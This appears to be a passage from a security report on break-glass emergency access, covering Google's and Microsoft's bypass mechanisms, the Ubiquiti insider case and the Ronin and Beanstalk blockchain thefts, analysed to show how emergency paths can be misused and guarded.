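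Cloudflare made emergency access available to more people and for more tools, which makes a lockout less likely but gives an insider more opportunities to misuse it. Its report doesn't explain who may invoke the backup paths, whether anyone else must approve, who receives an alert, when the access expires or who reviews it. Cloudflare may have strict rules for this, but without them the 18 backup paths would improve availability by weakening protection against misuse.

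### Why the path needs regular drills

Ordinary work doesn't use the emergency path, so a fault in it can go unnoticed for years. A real emergency would reveal the fault, but users would suffer the consequences. Design documents aren't enough to find such faults, because they show only the dependencies that somebody knew about. When introducing a test framework called BellJar, Meta (2022) wrote that circular dependencies are concerns "we cannot put to bed with theory or design documents alone".

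Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to look for hidden dependencies. They had reviewed the test thoroughly and thought its scope was limited, but within minutes users inside and outside the company lost access to key systems. The engineers tried to reverse the change but failed because nobody had tested the rollback procedure. They restored access within an hour using another method that they had tested.

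Facebook's outage allows a rough comparison between practised and unpractised recovery. By 2016 the company was regularly shutting down whole data centers on purpose, a practice that Data Center Knowledge (2016) traced to Hurricane Sandy's damage to internet infrastructure in 2012. These "storm" drills helped once the backbone was back. Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and restoring everything at once could have overloaded electrical systems or caused new crashes. Engineers had practised bringing services back gradually, and they did so without another major failure. But Facebook had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone, which was what kept its engineers out. Such a drill would very likely have exposed the failure of the out-of-band network, though one outage can't prove that it would have saved hours.

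Software can do some of the checking between drills. An article from @Scale (2026), Meta's engineering conference series, describes tools Meta uses to track dependencies and check that none would prevent recovery. Such tools can't check whether the on-call engineer remembers the procedure or can find the hardware key. In another incident at Google, the backup tools worked, and some engineers moved to secure rooms with backup access, but the company concluded that its engineers needed to know the tools better and test them more often.

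A drill also has to be realistic. If the normal login still works, staff may use it without noticing, and the drill will miss the dependency it was supposed to find. Google's *Lessons Learned from Other Industries* says that the company's annual disaster drills cause actual outages partly for this reason. Cloudflare held small-team exercises and then, on 7 April 2026, an engineering-wide drill with more than 200 people. One drill isn't enough, because staff leave, credentials expire and new software brings new dependencies. In 2019 Cloudflare had already identified the unfamiliar bypass as something to drill on, and six years later it was still promising more frequent exercises.

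Drills create a security risk because an insider can use the emergency path during one, when everybody expects alerts and nobody worries about them. The people who receive alerts should therefore have a list of the planned uses and investigate any use that isn't on it. They should also check that the log recorded each use and that the access ended on time, since a drill that tests only whether engineers can get in wouldn't detect access that fails to end.

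## Google's bypass of multi-party authorization in production

Google's engineers normally need a colleague's approval to change production, the live systems that serve users, but they can bypass parts of that requirement in an emergency. Google has published much more than Cloudflare about who may use its emergency paths and what happens afterwards, mostly in its book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) and in two papers that it last updated in 2024.

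Google (2019) counts outside attackers who have taken over an employee's credentials as an insider risk. One safeguard against both these attackers and dishonest employees is an automatic check called Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg runs programs across Google's data centers. Before Borg starts a program that can reach sensitive data, the check confirms that the code has gone through the company's review process.

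### One urgent change by two routes

Google's book gives an example of an urgent change. A group of backend servers, which process users' requests, is failing, and an engineer wants to reconfigure the frontend, which receives those requests, to send them elsewhere.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the normal route for running a job in production. An engineer edits the configuration in the company's code repository, and at least one other engineer approves the edit. If the change includes new code, a locked-down build system turns it into a runnable program and signs a certificate listing the sources. The engineer then instructs Borg to start the job. Borg checks the job against a policy written by the service's owners, and only a job that complies gets the cryptographic credentials it needs to act as that service.

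This may take too long while the backend is failing. The engineer can instead submit the job with an emergency response flag and a written justification, and Borg starts it even if nobody has reviewed the code. Binary Authorization logs the job, the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code. It also notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. Engineers can use the same flag if Binary Authorization breaks and blocks a deployment.

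The flag skips the code check but apparently not the limit on who may deploy. Only the employees responsible for running a service, typically site reliability engineers (SREs), can start jobs under its identity. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book, likewise recommends that break-glass access should generally be available only to the SRE team.

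Google also recommends "panic rooms", places with extra physical security, for emergencies in which the usual access check fails and locks everyone out. Google ordinarily checks the user and the device, and gives people no privileges merely for being on its office network. In a panic room, physical security partly replaces that check. Google doesn't say that an engineer has to be in a panic room to use the emergency flag.

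The rules are stricter for foundational services, which Google's security depends on, such as those that manage identity and access. Google says in its 2024 paper on protecting production services that even emergency access to these requires another employee's approval. An engineer requests temporary membership in the role that runs the service and cites an ongoing production emergency. If a colleague approves, the membership typically lasts less than a day. This is a faster form of multi-party authorization rather than break-glass access, because nobody acts alone. The colleague only has to judge whether the engineer needs access, which should take less time than reviewing finished code.

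Google makes one exception to multi-party authorization in production, for lockouts, where a failure might keep out the approvers too. An employee may then log in to a machine alone, using keys that Google stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware. Google logs a full transcript of the session. It hasn't said who can fetch the keys or whether doing so takes two people.

### After the emergency

When the frontend is working again, it may still be running a change that nobody reviewed. At least once a day, Binary Authorization checks for jobs that engineers deployed through the emergency route, or that no longer meet their policy, and notifies the service's owners. They can resolve the problem by having the same change reviewed and redeploying it without the flag. The snapshot in the log lets a reviewer compare what ran during the emergency with what the engineer submitted later.

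Google gives no deadline for this and doesn't say that Borg ever stops an emergency job automatically. An engineer's temporary membership could therefore end the same evening while the unreviewed program keeps running for weeks with the service's full authority. A daily reminder makes the program hard to forget, but the owners can ignore it. A company copying this design should make the emergency deployment expire, as well as the engineer's access.

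Google usually leaves the review of break-glass use to the team involved. Barrett and colleagues suggest that an SRE team review the previous week's events at its weekly meeting. Team members know the work, so they can notice when someone keeps opening a resource they don't need, whereas a hospital's compliance officer has to call the ward to check. Google looks for outside attackers centrally, because an attacker who moves between teams may leave only one or two unusual events in each.

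Google also ties many logged actions to a bug, ticket or customer case number instead of relying on free text. Software can then check, for example, that a support worker who opened a customer's payment details was handling that customer's case. This is much better than the hospital screens that accept any typed reason, although an engineer in a new kind of emergency may not have a ticket yet.

Google's book recommends making break-glass practice mandatory, with a team lead who can email people when their training or credentials are due for renewal. The lead may excuse someone who regularly does equivalent work. The book says teams should test the mechanism "regularly", but Google hasn't published how often its own teams test it. Renewal matters because emergency credentials have to outlast any outage the company expects. Google acknowledges that longer-lived credentials are a greater security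 risk.

### Safe proxies

An engineer with a general login to a server can run almost any command on it, and a reviewer may struggle to work out afterwards what the engineer did. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many of the tools that record such sessions. Google's alternative is the safe proxy, a program between engineers and servers that runs only the operations its policy allows.

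Google's book describes one called the Tool Proxy. A sample policy for it contains these two lines:

```
allow = ['group:admin']
require_mpa_approval_from = ['group:admin-leads']
```

When an administrator asks to stop a job, the proxy logs the request, checks that the administrator belongs to the first group, and waits for someone in the second to approve it. It then runs the command and returns the result. An approver can judge a single command far more easily than a request to log in for an hour. The sample policy is still fairly broad because it lets administrators run Google's Borg tool with any parameters, so the approver has to read them.

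A proxy can also reduce the need for break-glass access if its policy lets people run harmless commands, such as listing a service's memory use, without approval. In the 3 a.m. example, the AI developer could offer the rollback as a single operation that others had reviewed in advance, and let the on-call engineer run it alone.

Barrett and colleagues point out that changes go wrong in too many ways for a company to prepare a rollback for each. For emergencies without a prepared operation, they suggest giving an administrator more freedom through a restricted proxy. A colleague might have to approve each command, for example, or the administrator's computer might have no internet access, which would make it harder to send stolen data out.

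Deployment rules can block a rollback. Google's book suggests requiring a recent build or security scan, partly to stop engineers from deploying an old version with a known vulnerability. If the last good version is too old to pass, the engineer has to break the glass to restore it. A company can avoid some of these cases by regularly rescanning the versions it might need.

Safe proxies are part of Zero Touch Prod, a Google project that aims to have every production change made by automation, checked in advance by software, or sent through an audited emergency mechanism. Google estimates that the project could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. Google doesn't explain the estimate, which covers outages and not abuse.

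The proxy can also fail, so Google runs several copies and makes sure that the teams whose systems the proxy depends on have documented emergency contacts. Google also lets engineers connect directly to servers in break-glass situations, partly because they would otherwise resist using the proxy. An insider can still try to use that direct connection, but each use stands out more if the proxy handles most urgent work.

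### The version for Google Cloud customers

Google sells a similar check, also called Binary Authorization, to its cloud customers. On Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), a service for running packaged programs called containers, it blocks containers that violate the customer's policy. Google's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains how to override it. The user adds one label to the file that describes a pod, a group of one or more containers that start together:

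```
image-policy.k8s.io/break-glass: "true"
```

Older files put a similar setting in an annotation, another kind of tag. Google no longer recommends the annotation, but it still works, so a customer who wants to restrict the bypass has to restrict both the label and the annotation. The instructions mention no special permission for using the label, so apparently anyone who can create a pod can use it unless the customer restricts it.

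GKE then starts the pod and writes an entry to the customer's audit log. Google's *View audit logs for GKE* provides a query that finds these entries by searching for the label's name in requests to create or update a pod. The GKE example has no field for the user to give a reason. On Cloud Run, another Google service for running containers, the user clicks a "Breakglass" button and enters a justification.

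Customers have to set up their own alerts or use a monitoring product such as Google's Security Command Center. When someone updates a program that carries the break-glass flag, Google reports the update there as a possible threat under the heading "Defense Evasion". The finding lists the account and the pod and links to the log. If emergency use is rare, it is sensible to treat it as suspicious until someone has explained it.

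The label does not expire. If an engineer leaves it in a template, every later deployment from that template skips the check, even when there is no emergency. GKE also logs a break-glass event when the container would have passed the check anyway, so a forgotten label fills the log with harmless entries. Google's instructions end with a step to remove the label.

If Binary Authorization is unavailable or too slow to respond, GKE lets the container start and logs the event as "fail open". Google's *View audit logs for Cloud Run events* lists the same kind of event. Failing open keeps customers' services running when the check is down, but an insider who could disrupt the check could deploy a forbidden container without the break-glass label. An alert set only for break-glass events would miss this, so customers also need one for fail-open events.

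The published design of the bypass seems to have changed little in 2025 and 2026. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) explains how Google uses Binary Authorization but doesn't mention the emergency route. However, according to Google's *Binary Authorization release notes*, the older version of continuous validation, which monitors running containers after deployment, was due to end after 1 May 2025. Customers who relied on it had to move to a newer version or lose their equivalent of Google's daily check.

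### Three insiders

Suppose first that the insider is an SRE who holds the emergency role. Google has planned for this. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk by two Google engineers, lists a malicious SRE deliberately disrupting a service as one of the reasons for the project. On a foundational service, this person would need an accomplice or a careless approver. Google says many other services, including its Spanner database, have the same strict settings, but it doesn't claim all do.

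On the remaining services, the SRE can apparently use the emergency flag without anyone else's approval, since Google doesn't mention requiring any. The security team receives a notice, but unreviewed code could copy user data within minutes, and Google hasn't published how quickly anyone responds. The design therefore protects better against sabotage that engineers can reverse than against data theft.

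A thief using an SRE's credentials might also get past the second approver. Barrett and colleagues note that all the approvers may use the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over several. Their remedy is to make the requester confirm risky operations on a separate, more secure phone. This helps against the thief but not against a dishonest employee, who can confirm their own request.

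An insider who can declare an incident can also get past the rule that engineers must cite an ongoing production emergency to reach a sensitive service. Software can check that the incident exists and concerns the right service, but it can't easily tell whether the insider invented or caused it. The decision then rests with the approver, who sees an open incident and a colleague in a hurry. Barrett and colleagues warn that the approver may not feel able to refuse a manager, a senior engineer or "someone standing over their desk". They suggest letting the approver refer the request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of approvals.

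Google hasn't said whether the person who declares an incident may also request access because of it. A company could forbid this by requiring that automatic monitoring or another employee open the incident. The emergency flag may not require a declared incident, since Google mentions only a written justification. Even so, a declared incident would make the notice to the security team look routine.

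An insider who can edit the alert rules may be the most dangerous, because the other safeguards depend heavily on somebody noticing a bypass. Google requires review for any change to a service's Binary Authorization policy and says that it tightly controls the systems that enforce those policies, but it doesn't say who can change where the emergency notices go. Sending them to two teams helps, since an insider would have to silence both. The central security team can also add tripwires, which are extra alerts that few people know about. An SRE would have to find these before switching them off, though a member of the security team may know where they are.

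The daily check can still reveal the bypass if someone has silenced the first notice, but it may come a day later, and it goes to the service's owners, who may be the insider's own team. A Google Cloud customer is more exposed if one administrator can both deploy containers and edit the alerts. That person can turn off the alert, deploy with the label and turn the alert back on. The log entry would remain, but someone would have to look for it. The customer can prevent this by requiring a second person's approval to change the alert, and can send regular test events to confirm that the alert still works.

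### How often people use the bypass

Google says that temporary access grants are "exceedingly rare" for its most sensitive production roles. For foundational services they are few enough that a security team audits every one. This is good evidence that Google's strictest controls don't require constant exceptions, unlike the rules at the Norwegian hospitals. But it covers only those roles, where grants already require a second person, and doesn't show how often engineers use the emergency flag elsewhere.

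Google's scale makes a word like "rare" hard to interpret. Lees and Chuvakin report that Borg launches more than 4 billion containers a week. Automation presumably starts most of them, but if one in a million involved the emergency flag, reviewers would have about 4,000 cases a week. Spending five minutes on each would be full-time work for eight or nine people. Dividing the reviews among teams would make the number manageable but would also make a company-wide rise in emergency use harder to see.

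None of these documents gives the number of emergency deployments, the share that reviewers found unjustified, or how often anyone abused the bypass. Google may have good reasons not to publish such data, since response times and alert thresholds would help an attacker. Without these figures, outsiders can judge how Google designed the bypass but not how well it works.

Google says that human review before deployment doesn't suit some work, notably the repeated small changes made when developing machine-learning code, and that it uses "alternative controls" there. It doesn't describe these controls or say whether they have their own emergency bypass.

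## Emergency administrator accounts in the cloud and the Ubiquiti insider

Google built its emergency route into its own deployment software. Organizations that rent their systems from a cloud provider usually have something simpler, an administrator account used only when normal logins fail. This is probably the most common form of break-glass access. *Don't Get Locked Out* (Tiffiany, 2026), a post on Microsoft's community site, recommends such an account even to nonprofits.

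### What Microsoft tells its customers to set up

Microsoft advises customers of Entra ID, its login and directory service for organizations, to create at least two emergency accounts. Each should hold the Global Administrator role, which gives control of nearly everything in the organization's directory. The accounts should exist only in the cloud, so that a failure of the organization's own login servers doesn't disable them. They can't help if Entra ID itself is down.

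Some of the lockouts Microsoft has in mind are mundane, such as a mobile-network failure that stops administrators from receiving their login codes. Another comes from multi-party authorization itself. An organization may give nobody permanent administrator rights and instead have administrators request them when needed, with someone else approving each request. If the organization hasn't named any approvers, the job falls to administrators whose rights are currently active. If no administrator has active rights, nobody can approve a request and the organization is locked out.

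The emergency accounts avoid this because their rights never lapse. Microsoft says the role should be permanent and the credential must not expire or be removed by an automatic cleanup of unused logins. Some Cloudflare staff lost their access through such a cleanup in 2019. This is standing access, justified because keeping two permanent accounts, with their credentials locked in safes, lets the organization take permanent rights away from everyone else. If ten administrators keep permanent rights anyway, the two accounts protect only against lockouts and give a thief two more targets.

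Entra customers can also write Conditional Access policies, which block a login unless it meets certain conditions, such as coming from a company-managed computer. Microsoft tells customers to exclude emergency accounts from every policy that blocks or restricts sign-in, because such a policy might lock the accounts out during an emergency. The accounts rely instead on a strong credential, which can be a passkey, typically held on a small hardware key, or a digital certificate. This credential should differ from the method that other administrators use.

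The credentials go into fireproof safes in separate places. By default the accounts belong to no individual, so that access doesn't depend on one person being available. The drawback is that shared accounts lack accountability, as NIST warns. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Enterprise users*, part of a government blueprint, makes break-glass accounts one of two exceptions to its rule against shared user accounts, and calls for them to be closely monitored. Microsoft also allows a separate emergency account for each administrator, which promotes accountability. An organization that prefers shared accounts needs another record of who opened the safe.

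Microsoft explains how to build an alert for these accounts. The customer sends its login records to a monitoring service, which regularly searches them for the emergency accounts. A single sign-in triggers an alert at the highest severity, "Critical", which can reach other administrators by email, text message or phone. Misuse is much easier to spot here than in a hospital, because nobody should be signing in to these accounts on an ordinary day.

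But the customer has to build the alert and choose how often the search runs. If it runs hourly, an intruder may have most of an hour before the alert goes out. The suggested recipients are administrators, and one of them may be the person who has just opened the safe. A Global Administrator may also be able to gain the rights to edit the alert, so at least one recipient should be outside the administrator team.

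Microsoft's guidance calls for a "post-mortem team" to preserve the logs after an alert and decide whether the sign-in was a planned drill, a real emergency or misuse. The team then checks what the invoker did. The guidance doesn't bar the invoker from the team.

The organization should test the accounts at least every 90 days and when IT staff change. The testers first warn the people who monitor security. They then sign in, perform an administrative task and confirm that the alert fires. They also update the list of people allowed to use the accounts. The organization should change safe combinations regularly and whenever someone who knows them leaves.

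### The end of the exemption from multifactor authentication

Multifactor authentication (MFA) includes the two-factor login that Haga Hospital had failed to require. In mid-2024 Microsoft still told customers who required MFA for every administrator to exclude their emergency accounts and set up a different mechanism for them. That could be a hardware key, but some customers evidently relied on a password. On 16 October 2024 an administrator wrote on a Microsoft forum that it was still possible to sign in to the Azure and Entra administration sites with a break-glass account and only a password.

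That month Microsoft began requiring MFA from everyone who manages resources through those sites, with no exception for emergency accounts. Microsoft extended the rule to Azure customers gradually and said it had finished this phase by March 2025, according to Neowin's *Phase 2 of Azure mandatory MFA begins in October, Microsoft says* (2025). A second phase, from 1 October 2025, requires MFA from anyone who uses command-line tools or similar software to create, change or delete something. Customers could postpone it until 1 July 2026 at the latest but couldn't opt out.

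Customers should therefore still exclude the emergency accounts from their own Conditional Access policies, but the exclusion no longer gets anyone past Microsoft's requirement.

An emergency account without MFA is an excellent target for an attacker because it always has full rights, is exempt from the customer's own login rules, and requires only a password. An attacker can guess the password or trick an employee into revealing it without going near the safe that holds it. Microsoft reasons that an emergency account can manage the same resources as any other administrator account, so it poses the same risk if someone takes it over.

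Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication* says that MFA can block more than 99.2% of attempts to take over accounts. The figure is Microsoft's own and isn't specific to emergency accounts. It probably reflects many crude attempts on weak passwords, so it is a poor guide to how well MFA would stop a thief targeting one company's emergency account.

A reader of Office 365 for IT Pros' *Mandatory MFA Requirement for Access to Azure Sites and Tools* (2024) objected that the purpose of a break-glass account is to bypass everything, including MFA, and that a hardware key can break or go missing. Losing the use of a key is a real risk, but a second account with its own key in another safe cheaply removes most of that risk.

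The move to hardware keys may have weakened protection against insiders. Microsoft used to describe writing the emergency password on paper in two or three parts and storing them in separate safes. If no employee could open all the safes, signing in required a quorum. But one person can take a hardware key from a safe. An organization can restore the quorum by keeping the key in one safe and its PIN in another.

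Microsoft's MFA requirement applies to people's accounts but not to workload identities, which programs use to log in, so the exemption could return in another form. Merill, in *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account*, asked administrators what they thought of giving a program's identity the Global Administrator role for emergencies. The 817 votes produced no clear consensus. Such an identity would still work if MFA failed, but anyone who obtained its secret would have full rights without MFA. Microsoft's sample alert would also miss the login because it searches for user account IDs.

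### Nickolas Sharp at Ubiquiti

Nickolas Sharp stole data from his employer using his ordinary administrator access, not a formal break-glass procedure, and the Justice Department's account of the case doesn't mention one. The case is relevant to emergency access because he tampered with the logs and then joined the team dealing with the theft. Someone who had misused an emergency account could try the same.

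The Justice Department calls the employer "Company-1". TechTarget's *Former Ubiquiti engineer arrested for inside threat attack* matched the details to Ubiquiti, a maker of wireless networking equipment, and later press reports name it. Sharp joined in August 2018 as a senior developer. He was the company's administrator for Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and had credentials for GitHub, where the company kept code. His job included securing the cloud systems, according to The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case*.

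In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, Sharp downloaded gigabytes of confidential data. TechTarget, citing the indictment, reports that he copied 155 code repositories. He also altered the log retention policies, which set how long a system keeps its logs, and renamed session files so that coworkers would appear responsible. Prosecutors describe this in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

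Ubiquiti discovered the breach and told its customers on 11 January 2021. The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company* recounts that Ubiquiti had put Sharp on its incident response team without knowing he was the thief. While on the team, he sent the company an anonymous ransom note demanding 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, to give back the data and reveal a supposed "backdoor" into its systems. Ubiquiti refused to pay. Three minutes before the deadline, according to The Record, an employee received the message "No BTC. No talk. We done here." with a link to some of the stolen files.

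Sharp had hidden his internet address behind a virtual private network (VPN), which makes traffic appear to come from somewhere else. While he was copying repositories, his home internet connection failed briefly. When it came back, the VPN was no longer hiding him, and a log recorded his home internet address as he copied. Investigators also traced the VPN subscription to his PayPal account. When FBI agents searched his home on 24 March 2021, he told them that someone else must have used the account and bought the subscription. These details are in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential Data*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

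Days after the search, Sharp posed as a whistleblower and told the press that an outside hacker had gained full control of the company's AWS accounts. His work on the response to the theft made the story more credible. After the articles appeared, Ubiquiti's share price fell about 20% in two days, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value.

In December 2021 prosecutors charged him with the four counts listed in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. In February 2023 he pleaded guilty to three of them: intentionally damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. On 10 May 2023 Judge Katherine Polk Failla sentenced him to six years in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution.

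Sharp claimed that the scheme had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill" that made the network safer, but the judge rejected this, according to Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023). An organization that tests emergency accounts every quarter should expect to hear the same excuse. It could check the claim against a list of planned drills kept by someone other than the tester.

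### Keeping the invoker away from the logs and the investigation

Sharp could interfere with the logs and worked alongside the people who needed them. Luck played a large part in exposing him, since he couldn't have planned for his internet connection to fail. Payment records also helped, and he couldn't tamper with them because other companies held them.

Administrators often need to change log settings, if only to limit storage costs. A company can let them do so but require a second person's approval to shorten retention, and it can also watch for that change. Splunk's *ASL AWS Defense Evasion PutBucketLifecycle* describes a detection rule that flags anyone who sets files in AWS storage to expire in less than three days, because attackers may use this to delete logs. AWS records the change, so someone outside the administrator's control could learn of it while the older logs still exist.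 The company should also watch for logging being switched off, which a flag at Anthropic made possible.

Prosecutors don't describe what Sharp did on the response team. But a thief in that position can learn what evidence the company has found and whether it plans to pay, and he can point colleagues towards an outside attacker.

Ubiquiti didn't know to keep him off the team. A cautious company would exclude everyone whose credentials could have been used for the theft until it had cleared them, but that might be most of its cloud engineers, and it needs their knowledge. Those excluded can still answer questions without seeing the evidence or deciding where to look. Emergency use is easier to handle. If each administrator has a personal emergency account, the company knows immediately whose account was used and can bar its owner from the review. With a shared account, it has to bar everyone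 who could have opened the safe.

A small organization may reply that it can't separate these roles. Suppose a charity has two administrators who both know how to open the safe and can change the logs. If one of them uses the emergency account, only the other, a close colleague with the same powers, can review it. When that colleague is on leave, the only person who can read the logs is the one who used the account. Hiring a third administrator to review a handful of sign-ins a year would be absurd.

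The charity could instead send a copy of its logs, as the system writes them, to storage that neither administrator can change. An administrator could still shorten retention on the original, but the copy would survive. If Sharp renamed the session files after the system had created them, a copy made earlier would have kept the original names, but a false name chosen at the start of a session would also appear in the copy. An administrator could also stop the copying, so whoever holds the outside storage needs an alert if the logs stop arriving.

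Someone also has to read the copy, perhaps an outside security contractor or an administrator at another charity who accepts the same duty in return. Testing two accounts every 90 days produces about eight sign-ins a year. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take four hours, compared with thousands at the Norwegian hospitals. Reviewing only emergency sign-ins would miss someone like Sharp, who used his normal access, so the reviewer should also receive alerts about changes to log settings and unusually large downloads.

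An outsider knows the systems less well than a colleague does and may accept a plausible explanation that a colleague would question. The logs may also contain private information, which the charity would have to trust the outsider to protect. Neither measure would have prevented the theft of Ubiquiti's files if Sharp had finished copying them before anyone read the alert, but they would have made the theft harder to hide and kept at least one investigator independent of him.

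The reviewer should answer to the charity's trustees, because an administrator who chooses the reviewer and approves the invoices can also replace the reviewer for asking awkward questions.

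## Thefts through emergency powers at Ronin and Beanstalk

An emergency cloud account lets one administrator do almost anything. Blockchain projects that hold other people's money usually try not to give anyone that power, and many require a quorum even in an emergency. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, and normally nobody can reverse an entry. A bridge lets people use money from one blockchain on another by locking their deposit on the first and issuing matching tokens on the second. To release the deposit, a minimum number of computers called validators must each sign the withdrawal with a secret key. Other projects, usually called protocols, let token holders vote on changes, and software carries out those that pass.

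Thieves exploited arrangements made for urgent situations at Ronin in March 2022 and at Beanstalk less than four weeks later. In both systems, software counted the approvals. Ronin's software could check that five keys had signed, but not that five separate organizations had agreed. At Beanstalk, the software checked for a two-thirds vote in favour and had no way to tell whether the voters would still own their tokens a minute later.

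### Ronin's forgotten permission

Ronin is the blockchain behind Axie Infinity, an online game from Sky Mavis. Ronin's bridge had nine validators, and five of them had to sign before anyone could withdraw money. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine, according to Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building* (27 April 2022), so a thief who took over the whole company should still have been one signature short.

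In November 2021 Ronin had a heavy user load, and Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a body whose members make decisions by voting with tokens, and this one ran another of the nine validators. The DAO put Sky Mavis on an allowlist that let the company sign various transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

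| Situation | Signatures needed | Signatures available through Sky Mavis | Outside signatures still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2021 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| From November 2021 until the theft | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Threshold of eight, permission withdrawn | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Ronin's five-of-nine rule was weaker than it sounded because one company already supplied four of the five required signatures. The DAO's signature was the only independent check, and the allowlist let the same company provide that one too. Ronin still had nine validators and required five signatures, so an outsider could not have learned from the published rule that the check was gone.

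The attacker first compromised a Sky Mavis employee, one of many targeted by phishers on social channels. The attacker then got into the company's systems, took control of its four validators, and obtained the DAO's signature through the server that handled free transactions. On 23 March 2022, two forged withdrawals took 173,600 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth one dollar. The losses totaled $625 million, according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, hackers backed by North Korea.

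Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the first public notice, states that the attacker hacked five private keys. But it also explains that the fifth signature, the DAO's, came through the free-transaction server, so the attacker may never have held the DAO's key. The DAO could have lost control of its signature even if it had guarded its key perfectly, because it had let someone else use its signature.

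The Ronin theft is a clear case of temporary permission outliving its reason, though it wasn't break-glass access in the strict sense. Nobody invoked an emergency procedure in March, and the permission had been granted to get through a busy month. Two simple precautions would have helped. If the permission had expired automatically on 31 December, the attacker would have had only four signatures in March and would have needed to break into another organization. If it had covered only free transactions for players, the attacker couldn't have used it to empty the bridge. Neither of Ronin's posts explains why the permission was so broad. It was also unclear who was responsible for ending it, since the DAO had granted it and Sky Mavis had used it, and each may have assumed that the other had revoked it.

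Sky Mavis discovered the theft on 29 March, six days later, after a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. The company had no proper system for tracking large outflows. An alert would have let it warn the exchanges almost a week earlier, but the two withdrawals would already have been complete. Holding large withdrawals for human review would give more protection, and the company promised this for its new bridge.

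Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight the day it found the theft. It had chosen five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network or got stuck while catching up. That worry was sensible, since the bridge keeps working with four validators down at a threshold of five but stops with two down at eight. An operator who lowers a quorum to prevent lockouts also makes theft easier, so it matters a great deal who holds the remaining keys.

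The company also planned to have 21 validators within three months and eventually more than 100, because it considered the small number of validators the root cause. That explanation seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because a hundred validators protect a bridge only if no single organization can sign for enough of them, and forgotten permissions can accumulate among a hundred as well as among nine. A later statement, quoted in Blockworks' *Following Hack, Sky Mavis Reopening Ronin Bridge With Enhanced Security*, came closer to the cause when it blamed "trade-offs" the company had made "while racing for mainstream adoption".

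### Beanstalk's borrowed majority

Beanstalk issued a digital currency, the Bean, that was meant to be worth one dollar. People who deposited assets in the protocol received voting power, called Stalk, and could propose and vote on changes. Cyfrin, which teaches blockchain security, explains that an approved proposal normally had to wait seven days to take effect. A function called emergencyCommit shortened the wait to one day.

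CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* lists the function's four conditions. Someone must have formally submitted the proposal, at least 24 hours must have passed, voting must still be open, and at least two-thirds of the voting power must be in favour. Beanstalk expected people to use the function in emergencies and named it accordingly, but none of the conditions requires an emergency, so the function gave popular proposals a fast route at any time.

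A two-thirds threshold is hard to reach if voters have to own the assets they vote with. The attacker instead used a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction is cancelled, so lenders will lend very large sums without collateral. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* puts the loan at $1.04 billion.

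The attacker submitted a proposal, waited the required 24 hours and carried out the rest of the attack in a single transaction on 17 April 2022. In that transaction, the attacker deposited borrowed money in Beanstalk to gain voting power, voted for the proposal and called emergencyCommit. This function carried out the proposal and sent the protocol's assets to the attacker, who then repaid the loan. According to Halborn, a blockchain security company, the attacker briefly held 79% of the votes, more than the two-thirds needed.

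A supermajority rule relies on the assumption that people with most of the votes also have the most to lose from a bad decision. The attacker got the voting power with borrowed money, repaid the loan moments later, and so had no such stake. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* points out that the software worked exactly as written.

The slower route would have resisted this. Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* explains that voting on an ordinary proposal closed before anyone could carry it out, so votes borrowed during execution came too late to count. The emergency route measured support at the moment of execution. By shortening the wait, Beanstalk's designers removed a protection they may not have known it provided. The project later acknowledged, in a statement quoted by The Paypers, that its method of measuring votes did not resist flash loans.

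That left the one-day delay, which was meant to give people time to notice a malicious proposal. Halborn writes that the proposal apparently went unnoticed, but Blockworks reports that the developers said at a public meeting that they had seen it and "thought it was very strange". The attacker had disguised it as a donation to Ukraine, and it did send $250,000 there. Nobody seems to have worked out what the proposal would do before the day was over.

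Anyone who checked the vote count would have been reassured, because the attacker's votes didn't exist until the last moment. To see the danger, a reviewer had to read the proposal and work out what it would do if it passed. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) says that the development team shut off governance and paused the protocol as soon as it learned of the theft. The team did this on Sunday afternoon and could presumably have done it on Saturday, before the theft. A delay works only if someone is responsible for reviewing pending proposals and has the authority to reject them before the delay ends.

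Estimates of the loss differ by more than $100 million. Beanstalk Farms counted about $77 million in users' assets, excluding Beanstalk's own tokens, which is close to Halborn and CertiK's figure of $76 million for the thief's profit. The headline figure was $182 million, as in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022). It apparently includes Beanstalk's own tokens, which the thief couldn't sell for anything near their previous price.

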